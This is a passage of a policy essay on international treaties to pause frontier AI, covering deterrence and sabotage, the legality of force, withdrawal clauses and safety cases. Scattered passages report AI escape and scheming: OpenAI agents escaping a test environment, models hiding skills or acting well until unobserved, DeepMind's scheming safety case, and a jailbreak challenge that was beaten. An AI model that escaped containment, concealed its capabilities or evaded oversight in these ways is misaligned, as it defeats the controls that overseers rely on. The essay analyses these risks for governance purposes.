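Sabotage may also be a smaller penalty than it looks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the Center for AI Safety, quote critics at the research organisation RAND who point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses the project, which is about what it would have lost by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. That would slow the state down, but to deter it, other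 states would have to threaten something it could have kept by complying, such as its trade or the chips it uses to run permitted models.

The gain a government expects from a breach also depends on its officials' beliefs about AI. A government convinced that superintelligence would escape its control sees nothing to gain from building it, so it doesn't need to be deterred. A government that signed only because it was worried about jobs would still be tempted to cheat. Persuading officials that they could lose control of superintelligence may therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

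The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies comply. China's intentions are hard to test, but the difference in openness between the two countries matters because it affects the chance of catching a cheat. If that chance were 90% in the United States and 60% in China, the same penalty would deter the United States from cheating for a gain of up to nine times the penalty, but would deter China only up to 1.5 times. China would then need to accept more intrusive checks, or both countries would need to face heavier penalties. The institute also overstates how reliably American law would ensure compliance, since *Medellín* shows that courts might not enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to implement it.

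### States that never joined

A treaty binds only states that have consented to it. A non-member that trains a model above the limit has broken no treaty obligation, so the parties have no obvious ground for countermeasures. They can still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways. A United Nations commentary on state responsibility gives the example of withdrawing voluntary aid, and refusing to sell chips would usually also qualify.

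*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international human rights law already obliges states to cooperate against existential threats from AI. If courts agreed, a state that developed AI recklessly outside the treaty might be breaking the law without having signed anything. But a general duty to cooperate doesn't set a specific compute limit, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a court would need years to derive one from it.

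MIRI's draft goes much further by letting a party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. It may not seek territory or regime change, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

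A single state can decide to strike, and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. If the Council keeps to consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds only that the Council must report its review to a conference of all the parties.

The idea predates the drafts. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Yudkowsky called in 2023 for signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, like the one that joined the Western Allies to the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison explains why rivals might cooperate at great expense. It also explains the emphasis on force, because MIRI thinks some powerful actors find superintelligence too tempting to be deterred and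 that the coalition would have to defeat them.

MIRI concedes that the threat may not look clear, external or defeatable. Another difficulty is that a successful pause makes the danger it guards against less visible, whereas wartime allies can see the enemy advancing. China's Nationalists and Communists, one of MIRI's examples, resumed fighting each other once Japan was beaten.

### Force and the UN Charter

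The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against other states, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most of the coalitions on MIRI's list fought enemies that had already attacked someone. A training run is not an armed attack, and the developers running it may intend no harm.

MIRI's draft claims that the speed of the threat may justify striking first. Many governments accept pre-emptive self-defence when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might emerge later. In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, legal scholars Grimal and Pollard would extend self-defence to cover latent threats, a conclusion they call "undeniably controversial". Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. That may happen, but their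 prediction does not describe current law.

The precedents in MIRI's draft include Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They show that states use force against weapons programmes, which is useful evidence about deterrence but weak evidence about legality. The draft leaves out Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned.

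One could argue that a state consents to strikes on its own data centres by joining the treaty. This argument is stronger than self-defence but still risky. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may contract out of, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression to be such a norm. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence also let outside powers act for a limited purpose. Turkey invoked it when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there.

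Non-member states have not consented to the treaty. A clause that promises strikes on them might be an unlawful threat, and if a state joined because of such a threat, its membership could be void. Economic pressure to join does not make membership void.

### The danger of escalation

Suppose that one in 20 suspicious data centres houses a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies judge 90% of both guilty and innocent sites correctly. Among 1,000 sites, they would flag 45 of the 50 guilty ones and 95 of the 950 innocent ones. If states attacked every flagged site, about two-thirds of the strikes would hit innocent sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that such poor visibility undermines the use of sabotage as a deterrent.

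Hendrycks favours such deterrence even without a treaty, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, mildly at first and more severely if the rival persists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that this invites war. They argue that the race for superintelligence causes the tension, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments might attack a rival's data centre even without a doctrine. But a written permission to strike could make a mistaken or opportunistic attack easier to justify.

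The threat of a strike is least useful against the United States and China, where it matters most, because both have nuclear weapons. A strike on either could start a war as terrible as many of the catastrophes the treaty is meant to prevent. Each would expect the other to hesitate, so a breakout by one of them might go unpunished. MIRI acknowledges that if governments doubt they can stop a rogue project, they may abandon the treaty and join the race.

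### Giving states a reason to join

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A treaty can support restraint by making membership valuable. MIRI suggests giving members supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, with rich members sharing the costs of monitoring. Former frontier researchers would get funded jobs in safer fields, which would make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them.

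These benefits also help deter cheating, because a member that breaks the rules can lose them. If losing them would hurt a government as much as all the other penalties combined, $L$ doubles, and the treaty can hold even when the temptation to cheat is twice as large.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes a similar offer. As Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, notes, it promises to help states without nuclear weapons develop civilian nuclear energy. Such help can backfire. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to shared AI would be easier to withdraw, because the coalition would keep the chips and could cut off a user within minutes.

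The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to draw countries in. Its parties banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers. Non-members were exempt if they could show they were following the rules. In 1990 the parties also agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs.

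MIRI proposes denying non-members advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and banning imports of their AI services. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that such controls work. Within a year of Washington restricting chip exports, China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. But that was one country's policy against the state best able to build its own chip industry. If the United States, China and their main suppliers all joined a treaty, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy chips and little prospect of making them. If China stayed out, trade limits would probably only slow it down.

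Inducements also work best on governments that want economic growth. A trade ban hurt CFC makers because they needed customers, but it would put less pressure on a state racing for military dominance, which doesn't need to sell anything.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the NPT's record to argue against an AI treaty. It counts five states with nuclear weapons when the NPT was agreed and four more since, and credits American security guarantees with most of the restraint elsewhere. The count is slightly unfair, because Israel probably had a bomb by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. Of the four, only North Korea had been a party to the treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, so their cases show the limits of a treaty's power over non-members.

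The usual reply is that people expected far more states to get the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by US defence secretary Robert McNamara that eight more states might have it by 1973, with many others following as costs fell. Of those eight, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. An op-ed on ArcaMax counts 13 countries that had, sought or were considering nuclear weapons around 1960, and 11 today, nine of which have them.

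Neither side can show how much of this was due to the treaty. McNamara may have been too pessimistic, and American protection probably explains much of the restraint in Germany and Japan. It explains less about Sweden, a neutral country that gave up its weapons research and signed the treaty in 1968. Security guarantees and the treaty also supported each other, since a protected country could give up the bomb more easily if its neighbours had promised to do the same.

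Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, warn that the comparison inflates expectations. It also sets the wrong standard for MIRI's proposed halt. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than McNamara feared, and the world has survived. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, a pause treaty with the NPT's record would have failed the first time a state built one.

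## How a pause ends

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing frontier AI. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development resumed, and who would verify it. Hahn concludes that a pause without exit criteria is merely a deferral. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that a pause needs agreed rules for starting and ending it, and someone to apply them, but it proposes none.

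Delaying frontier AI can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. But a treaty that is vague about how the pause ends won't satisfy a government that gives up a lead and wants to know how it can resume development, or one that fears superintelligence and wants to know that the limit will survive the next election.

### Relaxation, expiry, withdrawal and termination

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP. If developers meet a relaxation condition, the cap might rise to $10^{25}$ while the treaty stays in force. (Lowering the cap as algorithms improve only keeps the original limit as strict as it was.) If the treaty has a five-year term and nobody renews it, it expires, whether or not AI has become safer. A state that uses a withdrawal clause frees only itself, while termination frees every state at once.

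The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. The parties can therefore end a pause by unanimous consent even if its exit criteria have not been met.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can't withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for ending or leaving it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the party must give 12 months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave a human rights covenant in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of every other party. A pause treaty with no exit clause would be just as hard to leave lawfully.

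Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But anyone drafting a pause treaty would foresee that. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary out of a treaty on Danube dams, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. A state that cited a new algorithm as grounds for leaving would probably be refused too, so drafters who want to allow withdrawal in such cases should write it into the treaty.

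### What earlier treaties provide

Finke surveyed nine agreements on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None contains criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set dates and rules for leaving.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice for leaving | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party ends it | Two years, ending it for everyone | Japan, 1934 |
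| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after an initial four | Nobody |
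| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after an initial three | United States, 2019 and 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, longer during a war | Nobody |

Some of these entries differ from Finke's account. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three. Finke also says Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty after 24 years, but Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the treaty ended two years later, less than 15 years after it was signed.

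The error about Japan affects Finke's advice. Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. That treaty held for its fixed term, but Japan gave notice just in time to end it on the earliest date the text allowed. The episode supports a fixed term with no exit, and it is a reason not to expect states to stay once they can leave.

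A treaty with an expiry date can lapse before its replacement is ready, as START did in December 2009 after running its full 15 years. New START took effect in February 2011, so for over a year neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces. A gap that long could matter more in an AI pause, because a developer could finish several large training runs in a year, while countries can't build many missiles in that time.

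### How states have used withdrawal clauses

Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state decides for itself whether that has happened.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed to need only one more day. Many parties still don't accept that it left lawfully, but that didn't stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. A pause treaty could close this loophole by stating that the full notice period starts again when a country revives a suspended withdrawal.

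In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Both treaties depended on the United States and Russia, so each effectively ended when the United States left. A pause led by the United States and China would be equally vulnerable to either country leaving.

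Under American practice, leaving a treaty is also much easier than joining one, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. When senators sued over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979. But a president can't repeal an act of Congress, so if the act implementing a pause didn't depend on treaty membership, American companies would stay bound by it after the country left.

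### Seven ways to loosen the limit

Finke sets out four desirable properties of a relaxation condition. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. Verifiability means all parties can tell when someone has met it. Preservation of sovereignty means a state that changes its mind still has a plausible way out. Precedent means something similar has worked before. Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

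| Candidate condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
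| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness is the only condition with high accuracy, but it is also the hardest to define. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. The council could instead check whether a fixed list of problems had been solved, such as proving mathematically that a system obeys its safety rules. Many developers consider such proofs out of reach.

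A test of current systems shows how a precise condition can go wrong. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model with safeguards produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty's condition for raising the limit had been 3,000 hours without a complete failure, the parties would have raised it a few days before learning that the safeguards could be defeated.

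Counting incidents is easier. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose, and a low count over a few years with today's models would be weak evidence about stronger ones. Finke makes both points, so the medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

A global project would let governments balance safety against speed without a race, but it would still need rules for its own training runs. If the project could not start without a particular state, that state could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

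Finke recommends specifying the conditions for relaxing the pause later. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke borrows this approach from the ozone convention, which left the details to a later protocol, but Finke's treaty would have limits in force from the start. Five years with a cap in place would also give the organisation better evidence of how safety research progresses under restrictions.

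This is sensible, but it gives more bargaining power to any state that wants to resume. That state can reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration and let its Executive Council change the limits only by consensus, which instead favors any council member that wants the pause to continue. A compromise would extend the cap automatically for two years if talks failed, and let a large majority end it sooner.

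### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke would also allow withdrawal on four months' notice. This is meant to give members time to leave and stay ahead of an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed expansion of a frontier data centre took about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

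The calculation works only if the cap is so high that reaching it takes a huge data centre. An outsider could reach MIRI's cap in a three-month run with only a few hundred chips, which would fit in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be too long for Finke's purpose. It might also be too short for the states still in the treaty. If the United States or China gave notice, it would already have the chips and buildings, and the others would have only four months to respond.

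Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. After leaving, it would still be subject to sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. They note that these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

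A state that leaves in order to race is unlikely to hand over its chips first. But the clause would make an openly hostile withdrawal a breach, which would give the other parties more legal options. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Plan A calls for something similar. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, because otherwise the renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

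### How a safety case is built

A treaty that relaxes its limits once AI is safe enough needs a way to establish that it is safe enough. One way is a safety case, which Britain's AI Security Institute says has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Engineers often split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for tests or records to support it.

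*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a template for a safety case about hacking. A developer lists the ways its model could help an attacker, designs a proxy task for each and shows that the model fails the tasks. This is an inability argument, because it rests on what the model can't do. A control argument relies instead on safeguards to contain a model that may be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will stop working as models improve. Anyone seeking to exceed a pause treaty's cap would probably need a control argument, since larger training runs are usually meant to produce more capable models.

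Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers for writing safety cases too late. Developers tend to write them for a finished model, just before release. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in established industries work on them from the start of design until they retire the system. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of choices made throughout their design, not only because of testing. Feakins and colleagues warn that writing safety cases late can lead to "paper safety", where they are used merely to approve what the company has already done.

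A review of a real safety case shows how much can be missing. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that such harm requires both exceptional stealth and an understanding of the model's own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the review, which took six outside reviewers about four person-months.

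The reviewers praised the case's clarity but found that it never defined "severe harm". It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's 185,000 employees. The reviewers then looked for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. One defeater is that severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any. The reviewers' other example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, fits less well because it cost just over \$460 million, below the \$1 billion threshold in their own definition of severe harm.

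### A safety case for one training run

Suppose a pause caps training at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a company applies to train one model with $10^{25}$ FLOP at a guarded site. The treaty allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model escapes during an approved run. The company's main claim is that this model's chance of escape will be below that limit over 90 days of training and 30 days of testing.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
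|---|---|---|---|
| The model probably won't acquire expert hacking skills | Skills grow predictably with training | Results from smaller models, and tests throughout the run | A sudden jump, or a model that hides its skills |
| If it does, the site's controls will still hold | Several independent barriers block every route out | Failed escape attempts by experts and existing models | The new model attacks better than any tester |
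| Staff will stop the run if a test goes badly | Stopping doesn't depend on the company's goodwill | An automatic cut-off, drills and inspectors on site | Managers explain the warning away |

The company puts the chance of expert hacking skills at 5%. It assumes that a model with these skills would try to escape, because no accepted test can rule that out. If the controls would fail against such a model 1% of the time, the chance of escape is

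$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000. That is five times too high, so the company has to show that the controls fail at most 0.2% of the time. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. The company therefore needs about 1,500 failed attacks, where 300 would have been enough to support the 1% figure.

A reviewer should distrust even the improved figure. If the model becomes unexpectedly skilled, it will also be better at defeating the controls than the testers were. If the chance of that is 5%, and such a model would escape 20% of the time, the overall chance of escape is 1%, a hundred times the limit. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, which is another reason for doubt. The company could respond by lowering the 5% estimate, testing the model more often or training it in smaller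 steps, but it can't rely on more attacks by the same testers.

Approval would cover this run at this site. It wouldn't allow the company to release the model, copy it elsewhere or train a successor. It should also have an expiry date, because a new way of prompting a model can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

### What a treaty has to add

Industrial safety cases usually go to a national regulator with legal power over the operator, but the parties to a pause treaty are states that don't trust one another. The company would write the safety case, but its government should submit it and vouch for the facts, so that a false statement counts as that government's breach of the treaty. When a defence ministry wants to train a model, the applicant is part of the government, which makes outside review more important.

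*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties validate each case, with a registry to store approved versions. For a treaty, the reviewers would need to come from several countries and have access to the model, the site and the staff. The DeepMind reviewers had little contact with the company. If an international body spent ten times as much effort on each case as they did, 50 applications a year would take about 2,000 person-months, or roughly 170 full-time staff, which is substantial but much smaller than the companies it would review.

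The standard of proof needs at least a definition of the harm, an acceptable probability, a required level of confidence and a rule on who bears the burden of proof. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would put that burden on the developer by requiring an affirmative safety case before each new stage of development. The DeepMind reviewers used a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. That standard catches problems that a number might hide, but it can lead to endless argument over which doubts are credible. A treaty could set a numerical limit and also require the applicant to answer, in writing, every doubt that could change the conclusion.

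Reviewers will sometimes split. Suppose five of them each misjudge one case in five, approving dangerous runs and rejecting safe ones equally often, and make their mistakes independently:

| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Unanimity blocks almost every dangerous run, but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Real reviewers would read the same evidence and share some blind spots, so all three rules would let through more dangerous runs than the table shows. Reviewers chosen by rival governments might also vote as their governments wished. Requiring dissenters to name a defeater, and a test that could resolve it, would make some disagreements easier to settle. If no test could resolve it, a treaty based on fear of an unrecoverable mistake should leave the cap in place.

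### How much evidence is enough

Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest lifting the limits only after four conditions are met: a strong alignment field with years of success, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

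Plan A would proceed with less, since it relies on control arguments to let expert-level AIs work on alignment before anyone has solved it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that vast numbers of fast, aligned AI researchers might do it in a few years. If they failed, Plan A would allow the pause at expert level to continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers the alternatives worse. No regulator of aircraft or nuclear plants would accept a safety case with that figure. Accepting such a risk makes sense only if the alternatives are worse, so Plan A's case for resuming depends partly on how dangerous it would be to wait.

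Nate Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that people working with AIs on alignment would converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off from modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. The danger is real, but it also counts against MIRI's own conditions for ending a pause, because a consensus can be wrong too and nobody can test a method on a superintelligence before someone builds one.

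Plan A rejects a full shutdown on the grounds that governments would be reluctant to accept one and unlikely to keep to it. If a treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 4% chance of lasting 30. If the annual chance is 2%, those figures rise to 82% and 55%. A halt lasting decades is therefore much easier to defend if treaties are durable.

The choice each year is between lifting the cap and waiting another year. Let $\Delta$ be the fall in the chance of catastrophe if the treaty survives the year, $h$ the chance that it collapses, $k$ the rise in the chance of catastrophe if it does, and $c$ the year's lost benefits as a share of everything at stake. Waiting is worthwhile when

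$$(1-h)\Delta - hk > c.$$

Suppose a year's delay loses 1% of what is at stake and a collapse would raise the risk by 20 percentage points. To be worthwhile, another year has to reduce the risk by at least 1.2 points if the chance of collapse is 1%, and by at least 3.3 points if it is 10%. MIRI's team thinks $\Delta$ could stay large for decades, while Plan A gives more weight to $h$ and $k$. Better safety cases would help determine what a year of research achieves, but not how long the US and China would keep their commitments.

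This yearly comparison can miss slow progress, because ten years of research may achieve something that no single year does. Nor does it help decide whether to lift the limit at all if research has stalled for good. PauseAI, a campaign group, thinks that if alignment is never solved, people should never train such systems. On expected value alone, a permanent ban is better if the chance of catastrophe exceeds the share of the future's value that depends on new AI. If that chance is Kokotajlo's 15%, someone who thinks half of that value depends on new AI would lift the limit, while someone who thinks a tenth does would keep it. Many people would reject this calculation because acting on it would let a few governments risk everyone else's lives.

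Lifting the limit too late is usually easier to correct than lifting it too early. If the limit has stayed in place a year longer than necessary, the parties can lift it the next day, although patients who needed new medicines may have died in the meantime. If they lift it too early, they may be able to restore it quickly. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency. But restoring the limit would not remove a model that someone had already trained and copied.

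Finke therefore envisages raising the limit gradually. With small steps, a mistake may show up while the models are still weak enough to contain, and each step can require a new safety case. Gradual increases work best for catching misuse and ordinary malfunctions, which people can see. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned model might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer had to. If so, a series of successful steps would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, and the parties would need a way to look inside the models before the next step.

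## How treaty experts and AI risk experts divide the work

Deciding when a cap can safely rise takes knowledge of AI, and writing down who may raise it takes knowledge of treaties. Few people have both, so it is tempting to split the job:

1. AI experts establish that frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause.
2. Treaty experts take that conclusion as given and design an agreement to carry it out.
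3. Neither group therefore has to master the other's field.

Other professions often split work this way. A lawyer can write the contract for a bridge without knowing how to calculate its loads, because the engineers attach complete drawings. The separation argument works for a pause treaty only if the statement "a pause is needed" gives the lawyers as much information as a set of drawings would.

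### Testing the separation

AI experts can't complete the first step by themselves. They can estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but the case for a pause also depends on whether a treaty would hold, which they have no special ability to judge. As the earlier example of a leaky treaty showed, a pause that is unlikely to hold can make matters worse.

"Dangerous enough" also combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger to accept. Governments have to make that judgement, and they don't all fear the same thing. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that Western governments and campaigners first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue. Many developing countries wanted to talk about access and economic growth. Some of them suspected that "safety" was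 a way to keep the technology from them, and compared it to nuclear non-proliferation. Dwan now sees more agreement on managing AI's risks, but treaty drafters still won't receive one risk case that every party accepts.

Even when AI experts agree on the case for risk, a treaty drafter needs to know their reasons as well as their conclusion. MIRI's draft leaves existing models running, but Scher (2025) explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the line between what is allowed and what is banned would have to move if someone had already trained a dangerous model. An AI expert might say "stop training" in both situations, but lawyers would have to write a different treaty for each.

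Treaty law also doesn't help anyone choose how large a cluster can go unmonitored. Scher's talk put the limit at about eight H100s, while the draft by If Anyone Builds It allows 16. A note to the draft says that 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but is probably safe for some time yet.

Some clauses really do need no view on AI. Every treaty needs a depositary, the government or official that keeps the original text and records who has joined, and the UN Secretary-General could do this for a pause as easily as for chemical weapons. Other clauses depend on the danger almost entirely:

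| Clause | Can lawyers draft it without a view on risk? | What treaty practice supplies | What depends on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositary and languages | Yes | Standard wording | Nothing |
| Inspectors' privileges | Yes | Immunities like those of diplomats | Nothing |
| Council, secretariat and budget | Mostly | Models such as the OPCW | How fast the council must be able to act |
| Entry into force | Partly | A number of ratifications and a waiting period | Whether a pause is worth starting without a particular state |
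| Changing the limit | Partly | Voting and adjustment procedures | How fast a fixed limit loosens |
| Response to breaches | Partly | Suspension, countermeasures, sanctions | How long a breakout takes, and whether resuming training endangers everyone |
| Withdrawal | Partly | Notice periods and required reasons | What a departing state could build during the notice period |
| Definitions and scope | No | Precise wording | Which activities are dangerous, and at what scale |
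| Exemptions | No | Application and review procedures | Whether the parties fear misuse, loss of control or both |
| Tolerated uncertainty in verification | No | Types of inspection that states have accepted | How much harm one missed violation could do |
| Relaxation and termination | No | Ways to record that a condition has been met | What evidence would show that the danger had fallen |

The rules for a treaty's entry into force can determine whether it ever takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A lawyer can easily draft either clause, but to choose between them for AI, someone has to know whether a pause that left out one major power would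 reduce the danger or just give that power the lead.

*If Anyone Builds It* took its three governing bodies from the OPCW and much of its voting procedure from the IAEA. This borrowing is sensible, since any council needs a quorum. But the draft's emergency power to change the limits without a vote makes sense only if waiting for a vote could be dangerous.

### The scientists at Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to separate technical questions from political ones in 1958, when they were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and disagreed about whether anyone could detect secret ones. Nikita Khrushchev initially refused technical talks, arguing that experts could not solve a political problem. President Eisenhower wanted the technical questions answered first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles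 told reporters the experts would treat detection as "a purely scientific technical matter", and that he did not expect them to need political guidance.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. The American delegates were three physicists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. The experts had seismic recordings of only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier.

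*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the delegations settled on a network of monitoring stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 stations. The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The British proposed 160 to 170, enough to identify 90% of events down to five kilotons, and the conference adopted a version of their plan. The scientists could use seismology to work out roughly what each network would detect, but not whether a five-kiloton threshold was low enough, and they settled that by compromise, as diplomats would have.

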